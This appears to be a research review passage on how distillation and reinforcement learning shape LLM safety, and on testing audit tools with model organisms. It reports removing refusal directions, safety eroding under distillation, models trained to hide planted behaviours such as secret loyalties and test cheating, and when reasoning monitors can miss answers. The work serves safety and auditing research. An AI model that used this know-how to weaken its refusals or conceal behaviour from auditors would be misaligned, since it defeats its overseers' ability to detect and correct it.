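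Removing a refusal direction from the activations increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. This result looks more general than the finding about opening sentences because it appeared with both kinds of training, so it is a safer basis for predictions about R1.

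### Losing safety by distilling on harmless data

A student that already refuses harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after distillation, even when the teacher is also safe and the data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger instruction-tuned models into smaller ones from the same family, using 15,000 ordinary instructions. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

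The training data used either a chat template, which surrounds each message with special markers that show who is speaking, or a plain format without these markers. Every test of the students used the chat template. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) on two benchmarks. The last column gives results for ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, without a teacher.

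| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat | Fine-tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
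| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

The chat template increased the loss of safety every time. The last column suggests that much of this loss is not specific to distillation, because ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template did about as much damage to Qwen on both benchmarks and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. The teacher's probabilities clearly added to the damage mainly for Llama on HarmBench.

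Budathoki and colleagues then gave the teacher and the student different formats. The damage seems to depend on whether the two formats match, which fits their figures better than their own conclusion that the student's format matters most. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when both used the chat template, but 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. On HarmBench, Llama's rate was 29.8% with both in plain format and 39.8% with both in chat format, compared with 11.4% and 13.4% for the two mismatched combinations. A mismatch may reduce how much the student learns from the teacher.

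The chat template also changed the students' refusal directions more than the plain format did. After distillation with the template, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. With the plain format, it was at least 0.97 in all three. A researcher could probably reuse the original direction in the plain-format students but would need to compute a new one for the chat-template students.

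However, preserving the direction does not guarantee that the model will refuse as reliably. The plain-format Llama student kept its direction almost perfectly (0.97), but the attack success rate against it on HarmBench more than doubled. All of these students were trained with rank-8 adapters, which can have different side effects from full fine-tuning.

### Comparing routes to a reasoning model

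*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares instruction-tuned models with reasoning models produced by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning or distillation. The table gives some of the paper's averages under neutral prompts.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
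| Responses judged stereotyped | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

All three groups of reasoning models did worse than the baseline on most measures. Privacy was an exception for the distilled models, which leaked personal details in 5% of cases after seeing examples of how to refuse, compared with 22% for the baseline.

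The columns are a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with distillation because the groups overlap. The reinforcement-learning group has three models. DeepScaleR-1.5B was distilled from R1 before its developers applied reinforcement learning, and the other two are versions of Qwen3-4B. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was distilled from a larger model without reinforcement learning, so the original 4B version probably was too. The supervised group consists of s1.1 models, which were trained on reasoning written by R1, also a form of distillation on text. The groups also differ in size.

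The largest drop that Kini and colleagues report is in safety, where the share of harmful prompts that did not get a harmful answer fell from 80% for instruction-tuned models to 20% for distilled ones. The test included no other kinds of model, so it can't be used to rank the routes. It also doesn't show that distillation removed safety training. The R1 students in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, not as the instruction-tuned versions of those models. Students like these may be unsafe because they were never trained to refuse. Budathoki and colleagues' students did start from instruction-tuned models, so they are much better evidence that distillation erodes safety training.

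### What reinforcement learning and distillation teach

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful outputs, so it can only strengthen behavior the model already produces at least occasionally. Distillation on text can show a student steps it would almost never have produced itself. This suggests that the two methods might change a model in different ways even when they lead to similar scores.

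In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to rebuild each reasoning model from its base model, the version before reasoning training. They first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The autoencoder sorted the model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step.

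The base model and these vectors together form a hybrid. At every token, the experimenters compare the predictions of the base model and the reasoning model. If the two agree, the hybrid simply continues. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations to identify the current category, and the experimenters add the matching vector to the base model. A small trained network sets the strength. The reasoning model thus decides when to take each kind of step, but the base model has to carry it out. The measure of success is

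recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score).

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, scored 95.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, while its base model scored 61.1%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering about 60% of the gap between the two.

The comparison at 32 billion parameters is especially useful because all three reasoning models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

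| Model | Reasoning training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation on text | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Across four sizes, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, although their individual results average about 8% without QwQ-32B. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that distillation also adds new ones.

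As a control, Venhoff and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size. Recovery fell below zero, which supports the method by showing that the vectors' directions matter. But they acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could also mean that they failed to find good vectors. R1-Distill-32B's hybrid needed steering on about 23% of tokens, roughly twice as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's, so a few vectors had to make up for more differences. Some of those differences may be in R1's writing style and have little to do with reasoning.

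The gap between the two methods also narrows as models get larger. At 1.5 billion parameters, average recovery was 81% for reinforcement learning and slightly below zero for distillation, but at 32 billion it was 68% and 20%. The gap may therefore be different in models as large as R1.

QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, but its recovery is almost the same as the distilled model's, which suggests that the earlier supervised stage explains the difference from Open-Reasoner-Zero. R1 also had supervised stages, so it may resemble QwQ-32B and its own distilled models more than it resembles Open-Reasoner-Zero. A researcher who treats "trained by reinforcement learning" as a single category could easily pick the wrong proxy for R1.

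### Reliance on written reasoning

A distilled model's answer depends more on its chain of thought than other models' answers do. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, mostly on common sense, logic and science, and recorded the answer each model favoured before and after reasoning. Models distilled from R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

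The distilled models' confidence in their final answer also tended to rise sharply near the end of the reasoning. Confidence stayed fairly flat in instruction-tuned models and often in Qwen3-32B, but it changed more in QwQ-32B, even when the answer stayed the same. The distilled models were generally less confident at the start, so some of their reliance on reasoning may come from this initial uncertainty.

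Zhang and colleagues compared R1 with its students more directly. They tested the models with and without reasoning, which they skipped by inserting a prewritten statement that the model had finished thinking. Reasoning made the students about 10% more accurate on MATH-500, and R1 about 5% more accurate. On everyday requests, reasoning improved the students' answers but hardly improved R1's. R1 is at least 80 times as large as any of these students, so the differences could be due to size as well as training.

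In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues identified attention heads in the students' middle layers that follow the chain of thought while the model writes its answer. They found that changing activations at key reasoning tokens could reverse the answer. They looked for these mechanisms only in the students. R1 may well have similar heads, but they may matter less there because R1's answers depend less on its reasoning.

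Whether a chain of thought influences an answer is separate from whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option, and examined the cases where the model switched to that option. In some distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue still moved the model steadily towards the suggested answer. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence in the suggested answer was usually high from the start, so the reasoning usually had little influence, even when it openly acknowledged the cue.

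Several conclusions from R1's students should not be carried over to models trained by reinforcement learning: that the chain of thought usually determines the answer, that editing it is a dependable way to change what the model does, and that a misleading cue has its effect gradually, through the text. If a student needs its written reasoning to reach a harmful answer, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of seeing something relevant. The monitor may find less if a model's answer is largely fixed before it writes the reasoning. The distinction between influence and faithfulness is more likely to transfer, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues found cases of one without the other in both kinds of model.

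The names of distilled models have already caused some confusion on this subject. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one reasoning sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, the answer changed for 88% of sentences in OpenAI's o4-mini and for 91% to 93% in two models listed as DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-70B. For most general-purpose models, the figure was below 18%. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning produces genuine faithfulness.

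R1 comes in only one size, 671 billion parameters, so the 32B and 70B models must be distilled students, trained without reinforcement learning. Once they are labelled correctly, they are evidence against the conclusion, because they reached the same scores by imitation. This leaves only o4-mini as a clear example supporting the conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty also cite work in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

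They cite another study that found distilled models mostly retrieve answers and then make up reasoning to justify them. This is hard to reconcile with the 65% of answers that changed in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the role of written reasoning isn't settled even among distilled models.

### Moving safety from pretraining into another model

Distillation can also run from a small specialised teacher to a larger and more capable student. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried this with safety learned in pretraining, which they call native safety. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, was pretrained on web pages that its developers had scored for risk. The developers rewrote moderately unsafe pages with more context and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. SafeLM's ordinary counterpart, SmolLM2-1.7B,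 is the same size.

Shang and colleagues tested how durable each model's safety was by fine-tuning the model for one pass on the harmless mathematics problems in GSM8K. They measured attack success before and after, averaged over four benchmarks. All the models in the table had the same safety post-training, and all except the first started from SmolLM2-1.7B.

| Source of safety | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | General ability |
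|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining (native) | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Distilled on-policy from a post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Distilled from SafeLM on SafeLM's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Distilled from SafeLM on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

Safety acquired through on-policy distillation withstands fine-tuning better than safety from ordinary post-training, but less well than native safety. Fine-tuning raised attack success by 0.6 points in the native model, 5.0 in the on-policy student and 11.6 in the model with post-training only. On-policy distillation thus closed about 60% of the gap between post-training alone and native training.

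Both the teacher and the method mattered. A student that learned on-policy from a post-trained teacher did no better than post-training alone, and neither did a student trained on SafeLM's own text. Shang and colleagues say the second student failed because it was not corrected on its own harmful continuations. They also measured the probabilities of several harmful words at points where SmolLM2 would have written them. On-policy distillation lowered those probabilities almost as much as native safety did, while distillation on SafeLM's text lowered them much less.

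In the native result, SafeLM might resist attacks partly because it is bad at answering anything. It scores 26.6% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Low ability can't be the whole explanation, since the on-policy student is as capable as the model with post-training only and still kept more of its safety.

Less of the advantage carried over to other model families. SafeLM and Llama split text into tokens differently, so Shang and colleagues had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. After fine-tuning, attack success was 11.6% for the distilled Llama-3.2-3B and 18.7% for the version with post-training only. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. Without the matching step, attack success for the distilled 3B model was 23.6%, worse than with post-training alone.

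The safety gap between the distilled student and the native model was larger after fine-tuning on harmful data. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe question-and-answer pairs and tested the 1.7B models on similar questions. With 10% unsafe data, attack success was 51.0% for the on-policy student and 57.4% for the post-training-only model. With 20% or more, those two models had about the same rate, while the native model's was lower, at 23.2% with 20% unsafe data and 40.8% with 40%.

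Some other properties that students acquired from their teachers lasted better. Shang and colleagues also used a teacher whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data, and trained a model that had this knowledge to imitate the teacher's lack of it through distillation. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the student's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the accuracy of a model that had unlearned the material by a standard method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

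The comparison of the 1.7B models shows why a distilled student can be a poor proxy for a natively safe model. Before fine-tuning, the student trained on SafeLM's text looked almost as safe as the native model, with an attack success rate of 0.31% against 0.16%. After one round of harmless fine-tuning, the gap widened to nearly 15 points. It isn't clear how general these findings are, since they involve only one safety-pretrained teacher.

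## Planted behaviours and behaviours acquired in ordinary training

Auditing methods are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows for certain what an audit should find. Researchers therefore test them on model organisms, which have a planted behaviour, and score each method by how often it leads an investigator to that behaviour. The score is useful only if the method would also find behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

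### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most organisms start as finished chat models, which researchers then fine-tune in one of three ways. Training on demonstrations uses conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour. Training on synthetic documents uses invented articles or reports that describe the behaviour, or that state a false fact as if it were true. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where only the preferred answer shows the behaviour. The usual version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

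−log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, p and p₀ are their probabilities under the current model and the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. If the two answers differ only in the planted behaviour, most of what they share cancels out, so the model has little reason to change its style or favourite topics.

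Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that training on narrow data differs from how AI companies train models. The loss covers only a small part of the model's behaviour, so odd changes elsewhere go uncorrected. The model may also represent the trained subject strongly in contexts where it is irrelevant, and they suspect that what it learns is fragile.

A comment on their post describes a small direct test of fragility in password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a toy task, the lock was more fragile in a fine-tuned model than in one trained with it from scratch. The commenter, who had worked on the original study, guessed that that study's results understated the number of examples needed to unlock an ability by a factor of 2 to 10.

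Cloud and Slocum also give reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune models narrowly and deploy them, so findings about such models apply directly. A future model that schemes against its developers might represent its scheming strongly even in unrelated contexts, in which case a model organism with an unusually prominent behaviour would be a fair proxy for it.

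### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how prominent planted behaviours are. They ran each organism and its original model on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five token positions j, they computed

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the organism − hⱼ in the original),

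where h is the residual stream at the middle layer. They then converted δⱼ into words, by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and also used it as a steering vector.

One of their model organisms had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The words read from its activation differences included "cat" and "kitty", and steering with the difference put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

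The study covered 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on harmful advice and six on a word-guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had learned, sometimes with the readings from δ and sometimes only by questioning the model.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject | Identified specific details |
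|---|---|---|
| Readings and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty questions, no readings | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, because every training example shares a subject and a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

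Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared fastest, training also implanted the false facts less firmly, so some of the reduction there may reflect a weaker planted behaviour.

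The study also examined ordinary chat tuning and found little or no trace. This is the study's closest comparison to native training, and it suggests that the method would find much less in a normal model. However, chat tuning has no single subject for a trace to reveal, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method would find one specific behaviour acquired along with many others.

### One quirk planted seven ways

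The *Model Organism Lottery* study by Szablewski and colleagues comes closer to that case. They planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

The researchers applied six of the seven training methods to a finished model: demonstrations, synthetic documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeated OLMo's preference training with quirk data included. That stage uses about 378,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers altered or added less than 2.5% of them. The model organism therefore acquired its quirk during a normal stage of training, along with everything else it learned in that stage.

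The researchers matched the organisms on how often they showed each quirk. The table gives the rates for OLMo on prompts meant to bring the quirk out. The submarine row leaves out the organisms trained on synthetic documents, which were too easy to identify from their ordinary answers.

| Quirk | Original model | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
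| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The researchers then compared each organism's activations with those of the model it was trained from, using four tools: an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described the differences on 20 unrelated prompts. An investigator model that had not been told the quirk then tried to guess it from these descriptions. For steering, an investigator compared steered and unsteered answers. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change between layers. For both lenses, a judge that knew the quirk measured how much probability fell on related words, which is an easier test than guessing an unknown quirk.

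Integrated organisms had the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and steering in almost every comparison. The main exception was the logit lens on the Italian-food quirk, where the integrated organism scored highest. But that score comes from a middle layer where logit-lens readings for this quirk were no higher than noise, according to the paper's appendix.

Szablewski and colleagues also distilled the organisms. They trained a clean model of the other architecture on an organism's answers until it showed the quirk about as often as the organism did.

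| Group | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated organisms only | 10.8% |
| All distilled students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained with DPO, including integrated ones | 5.6% |

These students complicate the claim that realistic organisms are harder to read. They acquired their quirks through narrow training added at the end, so they are no more native than the other organisms, yet some were as hard to read as the integrated ones. A low score is therefore not evidence that an organism is realistic. The researchers suggest that students may lack the odd style of the original quirk data because they learn from a teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. The researchers recommend distillation as a way to make difficult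 test cases with few resources, and it probably suits that purpose better than imitating ordinary training.

The comparison with integrated training also has a confounder. Integrated organisms started from OLMo before its preference training, so the difference in activations between the starting model and the organism includes everything preference training changed. The other organisms started from the finished model, so their difference contains little besides the quirk. The test is realistic in this respect, because an auditor looking for a native behaviour would also find it mixed with other training changes. But it doesn't show that the quirk itself is stored differently.

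Minder and colleagues have some evidence that unrelated training changes are not enough to hide a quirk. They compared ten false-fact organisms with the base model from before chat tuning. This made the difference between the models much larger, but the agent did about as well as before. However, those organisms had still received their narrow training last, after chat tuning. To separate the effect of unrelated changes from the effect of training the quirk last, researchers could run OLMo's preference stage without quirk data and plant the quirk afterwards, then compare both this organism and the integrated one with the same earlier checkpoint.

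### Why mixing gave inconsistent results

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted. Across eight comparisons in OLMo, it clearly lowered oracle accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

Minder and colleagues kept the quirk data fixed at 40,000 documents and let the planted belief weaken. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that the mixed and unmixed organisms showed the quirk about equally often. They also used far less data, between 224 and 1,440 examples for the OLMo organisms trained on documents. If the trace comes from overfitting to a large uniform dataset, their organisms may have had less of it for mixing to remove. Mixing is therefore a reasonable precaution,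 but an organism trained on mixed data isn't necessarily a harder test.

The ranking of training methods often changed between OLMo and Gemma. Rewriting the submarine data with a language model made those organisms harder to read, even when they expressed the behaviour at the same rate. The order of the training data had little effect, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was already hard to read.

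The results leave much uncertain about larger models and harmful behaviours. Both base models are too small for sophisticated deception, and researchers altered only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks planted earlier, for example in pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. Even their integrated quirks are planted, in the sense that researchers chose them and had a language model write them into the data. The study is therefore much better evidence that scores depend on how a model organism was made than of how native behaviours would score.

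### Auditing without a reference model

Most of the successes so far relied on comparing the organism with a reference model. In the submarine organism trained only on demonstrations, the logit lens at the last layer put 69% of its probability on quirk-related words when applied to the difference between the two models' activations, but only about 0.001% when applied to the organism's activations alone. Across all quirks, layers and training methods, the highest figure without a reference model was 0.08%.

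Oracles also did better with a reference. Their scores differed greatly across the Italian-food organisms when they had a reference, but were about the same when they didn't. A team that tested its oracle only with a reference could therefore misjudge which organisms are hard to read without one.

Researchers who plant a behaviour can use the model from just before the planting as a reference. The best reference for a native behaviour would be a model trained on the same data minus whatever caused the behaviour, but nobody could build that without already knowing the cause. A developer can at least compare a model with its earlier checkpoints, which might reveal something acquired in preference training but not a disposition that was already there after pretraining. Outside auditors often have only the released model, so the relevant benchmark results for them are those obtained without a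 reference, which are generally much weaker.

### Organisms that stay close to the original

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that planting the behaviour successfully is not enough, because the training can damage the rest of the model. They propose five measures:

1. How often the organism shows the behaviour when it should, and whether it stays normal otherwise.
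2. Its general knowledge, measured with MMLU.
3. The quality of its conversation, measured with the benchmark MT-Bench.
4. Whether a judge can tell its written reasoning on school mathematics from the original model's. An accuracy of 50% means that the judge cannot.
5. The share of words read from its activation differences that relate to the planted behaviour. This uses the method of Minder and colleagues.

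They applied these measures to 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The table shows their results for the five training methods available for all three quirks, averaged over the quirks.

| Training method | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Judge accuracy on reasoning | Related words in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 38.6% | 5.34 | 50% | 0% |
| Integrated DPO | 40.3% | 5.31 | 50.9% | 0.2% |
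| DPO | 38.6% | 5.24 | 51.3% | 1.9% |
| DPO, mixed data | 39.0% | 5.01 | 52.1% | 0% |
| Demonstrations | 38.1% | 4.76 | 55.1% | 1.1% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 36.1% | 3.93 | 58.2% | 0.1% |

Model organisms trained with DPO generally stay closer to the original model than those trained on demonstrations. Mixing in chat data made conversation worse on average. In other organisms that the researchers trained themselves, it always made the written reasoning easier to recognise, apparently because the models picked up stylistic features of that data, such as bulleted lists.

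Wang and colleagues then measured how well two auditing tools found the quirks. With the logit lens and no reference model, organisms closer to the original model were easier to read. Within each quirk, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with MT-Bench and 0.58 with natural reasoning. This result was surprising because one would expect a more normal-looking organism to be harder to audit.

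### Whether the two findings conflict

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to find, while Wang and colleagues found that more realistic organisms can be easier to read. The two groups mean different things by realism. For Szablewski's group, an organism is realistic if it acquired its quirk the way a native model might, while for Wang's group it is realistic if it still resembles its original model after training. Ordinary DPO and integrated DPO differ greatly in how the quirk is acquired, but the table shows hardly any difference in how closely the organism resembles its original model.

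The studies also rely on different tools. Wang and colleagues found their correlation only when they used the logit lens without a reference model. For activation oracles, the correlations with MMLU, MT-Bench and natural reasoning ran from −0.05 to −0.31, with or without a reference, and none was reliably different from zero. The logit lens with a reference showed no clear relationship with MMLU or MT-Bench either. Most of the evidence that integrated quirks are hard to find comes from oracles and steering, so the correlation doesn't contradict it.

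The correlation is fairly weak evidence about realism. It mostly reflects the difference between the nine DPO organisms and the ten trained on demonstrations or documents. After adjusting for the quirk, a randomly chosen DPO organism had a 96% chance of having a higher lens score than a randomly chosen organism from the other group. DPO could raise the lens score and preserve general ability for separate reasons.

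The lens scores being ranked are also extremely small. Szablewski and colleagues got their highest readings without a reference from the middle layer, and those were no higher than noise. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements with a different judge, so the same noise threshold may not apply to their scores. Running the lens on the original OLMo would be a useful check, because that model already mentions submarines in a fifth of its answers to the military prompts. If the original model scored as high as the DPO organisms, the lens would be detecting the model's ordinary habits rather than the planted quirk.

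As further evidence, Wang and colleagues retrained 80 organisms from another collection with DPO, so that each rule had an old and a new version. The logit lens tended to become more helpful for working out the rule when retraining restored more of an organism's general ability. Changes in the four measures other than the behaviour itself explained 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the rule's complexity explained. Of nine tools, only the logit lens and one other showed a relationship that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

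This comparison is stronger because each organism serves as its own control. The researchers had already found that comparing different organisms can be misleading. Among the old versions, organisms with more general ability seemed easier to audit, even for an agent that saw only ten of their yes-or-no answers, which general ability could not have affected. Simple rules were easier to guess and also did less damage to general ability when installed. Comparing the old and new versions of each organism removes most of this problem, though perhaps not all, because complex rules also needed more aggressive retraining.

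In their own collection, whether organisms that resembled the original model more closely were easier or harder to audit depended on the behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to bias its medical decisions by a patient's race, gender or age, and audited 163 versions. For race, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in organisms with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For gender and age, it revealed less in organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40 and −0.49).

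The measures are still worth reporting, because a damaged organism is a poor proxy for any deployed model. Wang and colleagues recommend repairing organisms by merging, which replaces the weights with

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism.

When one model organism was merged with the original model, the bias stayed about as frequent down to q = 0.8, while medical accuracy and natural reasoning moved back towards the original's. But merging only scales down the same narrow change, so it reduces the damage to the organism without making its behaviour more like one acquired in ordinary training.

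### Audits of larger models

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted behaviours closer to real concerns. The 14 behaviours include a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, opposition to AI regulation and cheating on coding tests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either demonstrations or synthetic documents, then trained the models not to reveal it when questioned. For this second step they used either supervised fine-tuning or a stronger method, KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. Combining each behaviour with each planting method and each concealment method produced 56 models.

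An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text outside the chat format.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model organism. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on those trained with demonstrations and KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate on the easiest group and slightly lowered it on both groups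 trained with KTO.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so variation in strength could explain part of the difference. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests that strength does vary. It screened 13 of the smaller organisms in the collection, which are based on Qwen3-14B, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model. If an auditing method fails on one of the other six, the behaviour may have been too weak to find.

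The success of the best tool may not carry over to native behaviours either. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, probably because the models reproduced something like those documents. Another tool had the organism write the user's side of a conversation. An organism trained to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a useful clue. If a model had acquired this bias in ordinary training, such users would be a tiny part of its data and might never appear in the conversations it wrote. An auditing tool can therefore exploit narrow training data without looking at activations.

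### When a tool fails on an organism

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pando* that if planted behaviours are unusually easy to find, a tool that fails on them should do no better on native ones. They trained 720 small organisms to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules. Some organisms also learned to explain the true rule, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An agent saw ten of an organism's decisions and tried to predict others, with or without a tool.

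They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions already seen, V any explanation the model gave and W the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy rises by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y once the rest is known. If W adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information), for example, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, the tool can't help at all.

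The experiments fit this. When model organisms gave true explanations of their behaviour, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examines their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each input affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

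The argument from failure is reasonable but has a gap, because an organism can also be harder to audit than a native model. The 80 organisms that Wang and colleagues retrained came from this collection. The original versions had lost some ability to converse, and some could no longer give any reason for a decision. The logit lens became more useful in organisms that recovered more general ability, so damage may have caused part of its earlier failure. A failure is more convincing when the organism clearly shows the planted behaviour and still behaves normally outside the planted task.

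### Behaviour that nobody planted

Emergent misalignment is partway between planted and native behaviour. Researchers choose the narrow training data, such as risky financial advice, but they don't write the harmful answers the model later gives on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this generalisation. The study also finds that different narrow datasets lead to the same linear representation of general misalignment, and that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaviour limited to the trained task.

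This makes it more plausible that a finding about misalignment could transfer. If training tends towards one general solution from several starting points, ordinary training that went wrong might reach it too. But all of those starting points involve narrow fine-tuning, and the result can depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced much less general misalignment when it updated every weight than when it used LoRA.

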